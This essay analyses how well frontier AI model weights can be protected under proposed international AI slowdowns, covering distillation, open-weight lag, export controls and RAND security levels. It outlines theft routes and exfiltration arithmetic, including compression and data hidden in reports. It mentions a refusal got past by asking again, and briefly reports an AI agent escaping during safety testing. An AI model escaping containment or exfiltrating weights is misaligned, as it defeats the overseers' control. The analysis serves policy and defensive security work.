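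The premise that existing models are harmless holds up reasonably well for the older open ones. DeepSeek-R1 has been public since January 2025 and gpt-oss-120B since August of that year, and no known catastrophe has followed, although better prompting or further training could still change what they can do. The premise is much weaker for the strongest models, which companies now keep private. Nobody outside those companies can examine most of them freely, and the judgement that they are harmless was made before many of them existed. Governments that wanted to adopt MIRI's plan in December 2026 would have to reassess them.

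If some existing models turned out to be dangerous, there would still be a case for a halt, since a world with a few dangerous models is presumably better off without more capable ones. But controls on training would no longer be enough. Scher said in his talk that if someone has already trained dangerous models, the line has to be drawn somewhere else.

The options for enforcement depend on who has the weights. If the dangerous models had open weights, governments could only control the chips that run them. Even the largest open models would fit on the 16 H100s that the draft agreement lets anyone keep without monitoring. The head of the technical staff could lower that limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Governments could also order owners to switch their chips off, but that would cut off the everyday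 AI services that the draft tries to preserve.

If only a few companies held the dangerous models and no one had stolen a copy, governments would have a better option. They could require those companies to account for every copy and protect it against theft, including theft by the companies' own governments. The draft would then need articles on weights as detailed as its articles on chips, and MIRI's plan would depend on the security it was meant to make unnecessary.

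## The case for a monitored slowdown with shared research

MIRI's draft can leave existing weights alone only if they are harmless. Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, can't depend on weights being harmless. American and Chinese companies would keep training stronger models under mutual inspection, and some of those models would match the best human experts within about a decade. Governments would then have to guard the weights while opening their data centres and research to each other, which makes security harder.

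In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, a deal between two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They recommend the plan but put the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. He summarised its principles as buying time, publishing AI research, spreading access to AI widely, and keeping progress reversible in case the deal collapses.

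### How the deal would work

Governments would begin by finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would move the chips to licensed "whitesites" that the other side's auditors could enter, and the monitoring technology is one or two years away. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also suggests that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Kokotajlo expects the monitoring equipment to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

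The untraced 1.5% is 15,000 chips in every million. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects, which would have far more chips. Stolen weights change that comparison, because 15,000 chips could run more than 900 copies of a model that needs 16 chips per copy.

Each country would regulate its own companies, but could see what the other's companies were doing and object. In the scenario, the two governments ban large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. They then let it resume slowly, and pause again in the mid-2030s when models reach the level of top human experts. They try to hold back better algorithms so that most of the progress comes from more computing power. Companies could trade permits for computing power, though *Our Response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that limits on algorithms are harder to set up as a market.

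### What the plan asks of weight security

The supplement *ai 2040 transparency plan* says any version of the deal should keep weights safe from the intelligence services of nation states. A leak would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. The supplement doesn't treat either outcome as "necessarily fatal", but it predicts that weight security will become necessary once models are as capable as top human experts. Governments could therefore sign before solving the problem and work on it during the slowdown, but they would be taking a risk with every model they trained in the meantime.

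The supplement separates R&D data centres, where companies would train models and run experiments, from inference data centres, where they would serve customers. Inference centres would run only approved models. They would accept any request but release only outputs that monitors had verified as coming from the model.

An R&D centre would keep its records in two databases. One, which no person could look inside, would hold the weights, the model's internal calculations, and some of the training data and settings. The other would hold nearly everything else, including the code and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from this second database, and whatever left the site would go into a free public archive. Members of the public could also rent computing time at the site and run experiments on partly trained models. They could use a model in almost every way that its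 developer could, without obtaining its weights.

The centre would also cap all outgoing data at about one megabyte per second and auction the capacity. At that speed, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 11.6 days using the whole connection. A thief who won 1% of the capacity and could disguise the weights as ordinary research data would need a little over three years. The cap therefore gives people time to notice a theft, but less time if companies learn to make strong models smaller. The public archive would make theft easier, because an accomplice who knew how to decode the hidden data could download it from there.

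Finished models have to travel from the R&D centres to the inference centres, and files that large need a fast connection, so that route can't have the same limit and would presumably be one of the best places to attack. The inference centres resemble a design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which aims for SL5 protection and includes links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND thinks builders could start today with proven technology. But the design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for many purposes, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Plan A would need something comparable for consumer chatbots and most other commercial AI.

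### How inspection lets secrets out

Inspectors with enough access to detect cheating can usually also see secrets worth stealing. The supplement considers a stricter arrangement, "filtered transparency", in which researchers and auditors work inside a guarded site and send out only reports that both governments have approved. Secrets could still leak through the transfer of finished models, data that auditors hide in the wording of their reports, and people's memories of what they saw.

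Inspections pose a serious risk of leaking algorithms and a much smaller risk of leaking weights, provided that inspectors can't carry out storage devices or plant equipment that transmits data. The idea behind a better training method may fit on a page, whereas a terabyte of weights would fill a million one-megabyte reports and is far too large to memorise.

The strictest arrangement, "algorithmic security", would stop researchers and auditors from leaving or sharing what they knew. Very little would leak, but governments would have to trust the people inside. A sealed site full of chips and AI researchers looks much like the secret project that the deal forbids, and a rival that can't tell the two apart has reason to start a secret project of its own. The Oxford report suggests a partial solution, in which a data centre that both sides have verified runs privacy-preserving computations.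 These can confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the data behind it.

Weights, algorithms, and the location and use of chips can each be secret or open independently of the others. The supplement describes the first four combinations in the table, and the last two follow from its requirements.

| Weights | Algorithms | Location and use of chips | Consequence for the agreement |
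|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Public | Visible to both governments | Anyone can check safety claims, and covert projects get the methods |
| Secret | Partly redacted | Visible to both governments | Auditors judge safety, and people who leave take methods with them |
| Secret | Secret | Visible to auditors confined to the site | Governments must trust the auditors |
| Secret | No new ones from large experiments | Declared and inspected | There is no new large-scale training to check |
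| Public | Public | Visible to both governments | Tolerable only while the models are harmless in anyone's hands |
| Secret or public | Secret or public | Hidden | Neither side can tell compliance from cheating |

No agreement can work if chips are hidden or if the weights of dangerous models are public, so governments have a real choice only about whether to publish algorithms. The proposal is to publish them, because its authors worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Publication would let outside experts examine safety claims that regulators would otherwise hear only from the companies. It would also remove much of the reason to race, since competitors would see any new method at once.

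Experience described on the blog Planned Obsolescence supports the first of those reasons. The blog's author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and helped write a report on the risk that AI systems escape human control at four leading companies. METR had to justify each question in advance and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. The companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers. The author thinks full publication would largely solve this, but companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States much of its lead over China. The author therefore considers a weaker system of outside auditors more likely.

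Plan A roughly estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each arrangement, though its authors say they are not security experts. One of them combined these estimates with guesses about weights, assuming that algorithms and data produce half of all progress and training compute the other half. The last column adds the case in which thieves get all the weights.

| Arrangement | Algorithms that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress that leaks | Total if all weights leak |
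|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 67% | 10% | 38% | 84% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 74% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 57% |

A tenth of a weights file is nearly useless, so the 10% makes most sense as the chance of a theft or the share of models that thieves take. Either way, a year with a theft would be very different from a year without one, which the averages don't show. Even the last column probably understates the damage, because a thief who has the weights can also skip the research that produced them. Confining researchers for years would do little for a government if the weights were then stolen.

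### If the deal breaks down

Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. The plan therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which new American data centres go in Mongolia, beside China, and new Chinese ones in Canada, beside the United States. Neither country could defend its own sites there, but each could destroy them before the other seized them. Both would then fall back on agreed reserves of chips, in roughly their old proportions.

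Wrecking a data centre also destroys the weights inside it, so the arrangement covers models that exist nowhere else, but it does nothing about a copy that someone has already taken. This gap matters more under Plan A than under a simple halt. Plan A steers progress towards computing power because governments can count and destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. But a country that had secretly copied an expert-level model would keep the product of years of computing after the computers were destroyed, and could still run the model on its reserve chips.

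An undeclared copy of the weights would also weaken the deterrent, because its holder would have less to lose from the destruction. The authors suggest that the reserves could include the weights of models that sacrifice efficiency for safety, along with chips that can run only those models. That would give both countries something safer to fall back on, but it would not remove an undeclared copy. One member of the team estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

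### Who decides, and what outsiders gain

Critics doubt that the deal would last even if the monitoring worked. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay with a reply from Kokotajlo, discusses an episode the scenario sets in 2031, in which a Chinese company gets promising results with models that keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts it too. The critic objects that a real agreement would include a procedure for settling such disputes, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to do. Plan A has few steps between an argument and the destruction of both countries' data centres. Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better structure, and that even a loose deal is better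 than none.

The essay also compares the threat with nuclear deterrence, which depends on radar that can show whether missiles are in the air. Governments would instead have to infer a dangerous AI project from the opinions of experts who often disagree, and a theft of weights might leave even less evidence. One side might also destroy the data centres for unrelated reasons, for example because its own economy depended less on them. The critic doubts that China would sign, since the American lead in AI is only about eight months and China leads in many other industries. Kokotajlo conceded that China would have less reason to want a deal if it were catching up, but thought the United States would then have more.

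Algorism, the website of a project that promotes standards of conduct, points out that in the plan's own list of possible failures, the instruments often work but officials explain away the warnings. Publication helps because outsiders could challenge a bad judgement, though not overrule it. The site's remedy, personal commitments to truthfulness and responsibility, seems too weak for officials under that much pressure.

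Monitoring could also compromise ordinary users' privacy. The critical essay reports that governments could read most of what people send to AI systems, and that the plan would ban further advanced open-weight models, so few people could avoid this by running a strong model themselves. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". That is hard to reconcile with the supplement's weight security requirement unless open models stay well below expert level.

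Publishing algorithms would help everyone outside the deal, including governments that refused to join. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and to have Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know the dangerous method, and either could use it in secret. One of the plan's authors was open to tighter restrictions but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

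How much outsiders gain from published methods depends on the chips they can find. If those methods cut the necessary compute to a third, 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over six months instead of 19.

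## The case that guarding weights would change little

The positions described so far all assume that someone who can't copy a frontier model's weights will struggle to get a model like it. Sceptics doubt this, because developers publish comparable models within months and rivals can learn a great deal from a model just by using it. Others raise separate objections. Some expect governments to restrain each other with threats of sabotage instead of treaties, and some worry that demanding security would delay any agreement and leave AI to a few firms.

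### How closely published models follow

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. The lag averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025.

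That test favors open models. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November, so on the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

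*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to work for an expert with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

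If these figures are right, a government could spend years building protection against the best spies and gain only a few months of exclusive use. An attacker could wait and download an equivalent that nobody monitors. Waiting would also save money. AISI estimated that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 in computing with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

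There are good reasons to think the lag is longer. Epoch AI's researchers point out that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't practise on, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months.

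The lag may also be longest for the most dangerous abilities. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest ability of this kind was therefore still available only in closed models. AISI also considers a lead of a few months valuable, since defenders can use it to repair their systems.

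All these measurements were made while both groups kept training. Under a pause, the gap might last for years or close for good, depending on how much compute an open developer needs to catch up. Epoch's data suggest that it can be little. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2 after a training run of about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 had scored 147.4 six months earlier, after a run 86 times as large. Epoch calls its estimate for the Grok 4 run speculative, and the difference in scores is within the margin of error. Under the loosest cap that Scholefield and colleagues reported, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Moonshot could lawfully train and publish a model like Kimi K2.5. Anyone could then download a model roughly equal to Grok 4, so guarding Grok 4's weights would achieve little. MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid the run.

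### Learning from a model without its weights

Better training methods probably explain much of that efficiency, but some of it may come from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as a legitimate method that companies routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. The company objects to rivals who do it through fraudulent accounts.

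Weight security can't prevent a developer from training its model on a stronger model's outputs, because the stronger model never leaves its own developer's servers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September it had counted close to 200 million suspicious exchanges.

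If the exchanges in the Alibaba case averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total about 29 billion tokens. Training a trillion-weight model on them once would take at most 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about four months on 16 H100s. A small unregistered cluster could do this, although it would exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit that MIRI's draft sets for post-training. A developer could stay below the limit by using only the most useful half of the exchanges.

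Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, argues that American companies can't easily shut out such customers. A grey market already sells access to American models in China, where the companies don't offer it. Intermediaries supply foreign phone numbers and forged identity documents, or travel to poor countries to recruit people who will pass the identity checks in person. Relay services hide where requests come from and charge as little as a tenth of the official price. They can afford this partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese model makers, so professors, students and programmers generate training data for distillation by using the service. Uren expects any restriction short of a complete ban to have limited effect.

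### What officials alleged about Kimi K3, and what anyone showed

The best-known dispute over distillation began when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 was the largest open-weight language model so far, and it beat several American flagship models on some benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, soon wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" for K3's development. Fable 5 was then one of Anthropic's strongest models. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had built a platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions, The Standard reported.

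The public evidence fell well short of the accusation. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a widely shared screenshot showed K3 calling itself Claude, and a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. This fits distillation, but a model could instead pick up the name from the many Claude conversations on the web. These answers also don't establish that the source was Fable rather than an older Claude model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers criticised the lack of evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

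The timing counts somewhat against the allegation that Moonshot distilled Fable to train K3. One pseudonymous commentator claimed that Moonshot was testing K3 internally in April or May, before it could have made much use of Fable. Anthropic also switched Fable off for all customers for roughly the second half of June. But developers often add distilled data late, in post-training, so an early start on K3 doesn't rule out distillation. Moonshot attributed K3's gains to architectural changes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published by Anthropic, disclosed in September that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the company named Moonshot among the developers behind distillation campaigns. Anthropic has the best records of who used its models, but it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

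Moonshot either learned from an American model by querying it or came close to the frontier with its own methods. Nobody accused it of copying a weights file, so the dispute over which happened hardly matters to the argument about weight security.

The best reply is that distillation is slower and less complete than theft, and companies can make it harder. According to unnamed sources in a late-November Reuters report, published in the Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, safeguards against distillation had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai's next flagship missed its November release date partly for this reason. Moonshot was finding it harder to get data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so it had started distilling models from Google and Meta. This suggests that the safeguards work but need to cover every company with a strong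 model.

Distillation doesn't replace the first training run either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, while limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. A training cap would therefore still restrict a developer that relies on distillation, but not one that steals the weights.

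### What export controls can reach

The American government has tried to stop the spread of models through export controls, with mixed results. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department had lifted the controls by 30 June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they prevented everyone from using the models.

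Published weights are even harder to control because nobody needs a company's permission anymore. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Distillation also largely escapes these controls. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

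Chips remain the easiest chokepoint to use. Since 19 November, operators of data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about six and a half weeks, or run more than 40 copies of a model that needs 16 chips. The rule should therefore hinder the training of the next Chinese flagship model far more than the use or adaptation of models that are already public.

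### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

Weight security might also matter less if states never sign a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter one another without one. They expect a state that sees a rival approaching decisive superiority in AI to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. It could covertly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, or bomb the site. Large AI projects are easy to damage, so no state could count on winning the race, and each would have reason to hold back. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

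Deterrence of this kind needs no inspectors and no count of copies, and Barnett and Scher think it even requires that rival governments can see into each other's projects. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also call for weight security. They pair deterrence with a nonproliferation policy, under which governments would keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A threat to wreck a data centre can restrain a government that owns one, but it would do little to deter a group running a stolen model on a few servers in an unknown location.

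Sabotage also requires confidence about what a rival has done, which can be hard to establish. In the Kimi K3 dispute, Washington made a specific accusation about a model that anyone could query, and experts still disagreed about whether it was true. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, warned that Chinese retaliation against sanctions could derail both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit, but the summit went ahead. An attack on a data centre based on a mistaken accusation would be much harder to put right.

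### Delay and concentration

People who want an agreement soon worry instead that security work is never finished, because attackers improve as well as defenders. If governments made security a precondition, any government that disliked the treaty could always ask for more protection before signing. Protection against the most capable states would also be too expensive for universities and most start-ups. If the same rules stopped companies from publishing strong models, nearly everyone would have to buy access from the few firms that could meet the standard.

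David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, made a version of this case during the Kimi K3 dispute. He wrote that the leading American labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", and that the United States would keep winning if it didn't "sabotage ourselves with unnecessary rules". He was arguing about American restrictions on Chinese models and did not mention a pause. But the commercial interest he described is real. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against the cheaper Chinese models, which account for about 60% of American companies' use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

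Open weights also have practical advantages that closed services lack. According to AISI, users can run an open model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. In June, a government order left Anthropic's customers without Fable overnight. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to contain an attack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during safety testing, because the safeguards on American closed models hindered the defence.

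The strongest reply accepts most of this. Yoshua Bengio told a Chinese AI forum in July that releasing weights is irreversible and that safeguards are easier to remove from open models than from closed ones. He proposed testing models and sharing those below a threshold of risk. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* recommends a similar approach, with more openness for models that have better evidence of safety. A threshold based on danger would leave most open models unrestricted and would treat large and small companies the same if their models were equally dangerous. Governments could also phase in security after signing, as Plan A would, which removes most of the worry about delay.

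The concern about concentration is harder to answer. Above the threshold, a few firms would still control the strongest models, and a ban on publication would protect them from competition. Plan A's rented access would preserve some of the research benefits, but it wouldn't give users a model that nobody can take away.

### One line for release and for security

The Centre for Future Generations describes a mismatch from 2025 that a treaty could easily repeat. Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept the weights private. DeepSeek published an update of its R1 model that scored similarly on general benchmarks, though those are a poor guide to weapons risk. If a treaty made Anthropic protect Opus 4 against foreign spies but left DeepSeek free to publish an equally dangerous model, it would burden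 Anthropic heavily without stopping anyone from getting that ability.

| Publication of dangerous models | Security for closed weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Strong | Outsiders get an equivalent once an open developer catches up |
| Allowed | Weak | Outsiders get one by download or theft, whichever comes first |
| Banned | Weak | Law-abiding developers keep their weights private, but a thief can use or publish them |
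| Banned | Strong | Outsiders must rely on distillation or train their own model |

The simplest consistent rule would set one threshold for both publication and security. Developers could publish any model below it without special protection, but would have to keep the weights of any model above it private and guarded. FLOP alone would be a poor basis for the threshold, since Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute. Governments would therefore need tests of dangerous abilities that both sides accepted, and a margin for later improvements to published models.

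Neither country has such a rule. Chinese developers must pass government safety and content reviews before release, but the rules don't cover changes that users make afterwards. American companies can choose to submit models to a government centre for testing. In July the American government was considering restrictions on Chinese open models, while the Chinese government considered limiting foreign access to them in retaliation. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance at the MATS research programme, thought it plausible that China would reconsider open releases of frontier models, but said the bar was high.

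If open models follow closed ones by four to seven months, governments also have about that long to agree on a release rule after the first closed model crosses the line. After that, an open developer may publish an equivalent model, and security at the first company would not reverse the release.

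## How well frontier weights are protected today

A rule requiring developers to keep dangerous models private works only if they can prevent theft of the weights. Today they can probably protect weights from ordinary criminals. Several research groups think the strongest intelligence services could steal them, and AI agents are starting to give weaker attackers skills that used to be rare. Evidence is limited because companies seldom publish how their defences perform under attack and successful spies don't disclose their thefts.

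### RAND's five levels

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND (2024) study by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Companies were promising security in proportion to the danger of their models, but outsiders couldn't tell which attackers a given promise covered. Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at AI companies. They defined five classes of attacker, listed the ways each might reach the weights, and worked out which defences would be needed.

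RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. An attacker can run malicious code on the company's machines, steal passwords, break the system that checks identities, or get around it by finding a less guarded copy of the weights. Some attacks exploit AI software itself. Others reach machines with no internet connection, for example by picking up the faint signals that computers give off. Thieves can also break into the building, tamper with suppliers, blackmail an employee or get their own candidate hired. The great majority of these attacks have happened in practice, and some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full control of a device sells for $180. A company with excellent software security can still lose a model to a bribed engineer, because strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another.

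The experts rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each route against an average technology company. Eight routes seemed out of reach for all but the two strongest classes, which are mainly state agencies. The ratings are for a single operation, and the chance of success rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 10% chance, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A pause gives thieves time for more attempts, since a frontier model stays worth stealing for years when development is frozen.

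| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Ordinary commercial security products, access controls and login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on guarded servers, records of every sensitive use, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
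| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Each security level is defined by the attackers it should stop, and its measures are RAND's estimate of what that requires. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and thought the missing defences might take about five years to develop.

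The study mostly covers foreign spies who work in secret. RAND adds that companies would find it much harder to protect their weights in a country whose intelligence services use force domestically, which is the case a treaty partner has to worry about.

### What the companies have achieved

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies on SL5, the highest security level. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving towards solid SL3. Perhaps a few had started on parts of SL4, and some were far behind. Companies don't publish their levels, so this was her own impression from dealing with them. She said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, although she expected the practice to fade.

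Company announcements from 2025 fit her estimate. When Anthropic released Opus 4 that May, it described more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous ability, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's framework also tied security to capability. These documents describe the companies' goals, and a company that recommends SL3 may not have reached it.

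The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, judges current security more harshly. Its researchers wrote in 2026 that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies are "not currently able to prevent their exfiltration". They want the government to do more about the problem, and they don't point to a particular theft. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that data centres now going up are "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats". Companies will put many of them outside the West, where IAPS considers them especially vulnerable.

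Leading Chinese developers often publish their weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 and Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, so those weights don't need protection after release. How well these companies protect weights before release is harder to judge. A treaty that banned publishing dangerous models would make this question urgent, because the companies would have to protect weights they now give away.

### Leaks and thefts so far

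The public record contains leaks but no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model. RAND counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it.

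In both cases, the developer had shared the file and someone with access passed it on, so nobody had to break into its servers. Mistral's leaked model was also an older one, prepared for its first customers, so the loss shows little about how well the company protected its best models. But a treaty that let companies share weights with outside researchers or customers would create the same risk with every recipient.

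Employees have taken other secrets. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left in 2024 with more than 500 documents on chip design. The case shows that a trusted employee of a company known for good security could remove valuable material, though not that he could have removed a terabyte of model weights.

Theft by a state might take years to surface. RAND reports that most advanced attackers stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of never became public. If a government had copied a frontier model in 2025, its rivals could easily sign a pause in 2027 without knowing about the theft.

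### Defences against copying

Security specialists disagree about which measures protect weights best. The RAND study and later plans both include four: keeping fewer copies, limiting outgoing data, encrypting weights during use, and requiring approval by two people.

Every forgotten backup of a model's weights is another copy that can be stolen, and it is often easier to steal. RAND therefore advises companies to move all copies onto a few monitored systems and let fewer people access them. Some of its experts insisted that only a few dozen people or fewer should have access, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Software can ease the conflict between limiting access and doing research by letting researchers study or adapt a model through an interface that doesn't give them the weights.

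Limits on outgoing data, such as the cap in Plan A, rely on the large size of the weight file. To make the theft of one terabyte take ten years, a company has to hold outgoing data to about 3.2 kilobytes per second. That is roughly 800 tokens of plain text per second, or sixteen conversations at 50 tokens per second each. This might be enough for a small group of researchers, but not for a company with millions of customers. The limit also has to be in the hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift it. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

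*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression weakens these limits, because a thief can send a smaller file. Companies therefore can't set a limit from the file's full size alone. Brown's team also tested forensic watermarks, hidden marks that let the owner recognise a stolen copy, and considered them cheap and effective. Mistral had watermarked the file that leaked in 2024. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it would help a government prove one to its treaty partners. The dispute over Kimi K3, in which officials and researchers couldn't agree on what Moonshot had done, shows why such proof would be useful. However, someone would have to examine the suspected copy, which a state running a stolen model in secret would not allow.

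Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing partly closes this gap by making the weights readable only inside a sealed area of the processor, where even the machine's operator can't inspect them and the usual debugging tools don't work. The processor can also issue a signed report on the code it is running, which inspectors could use to check other rules of an agreement. Experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, though the technology was not yet ready for everyday use.

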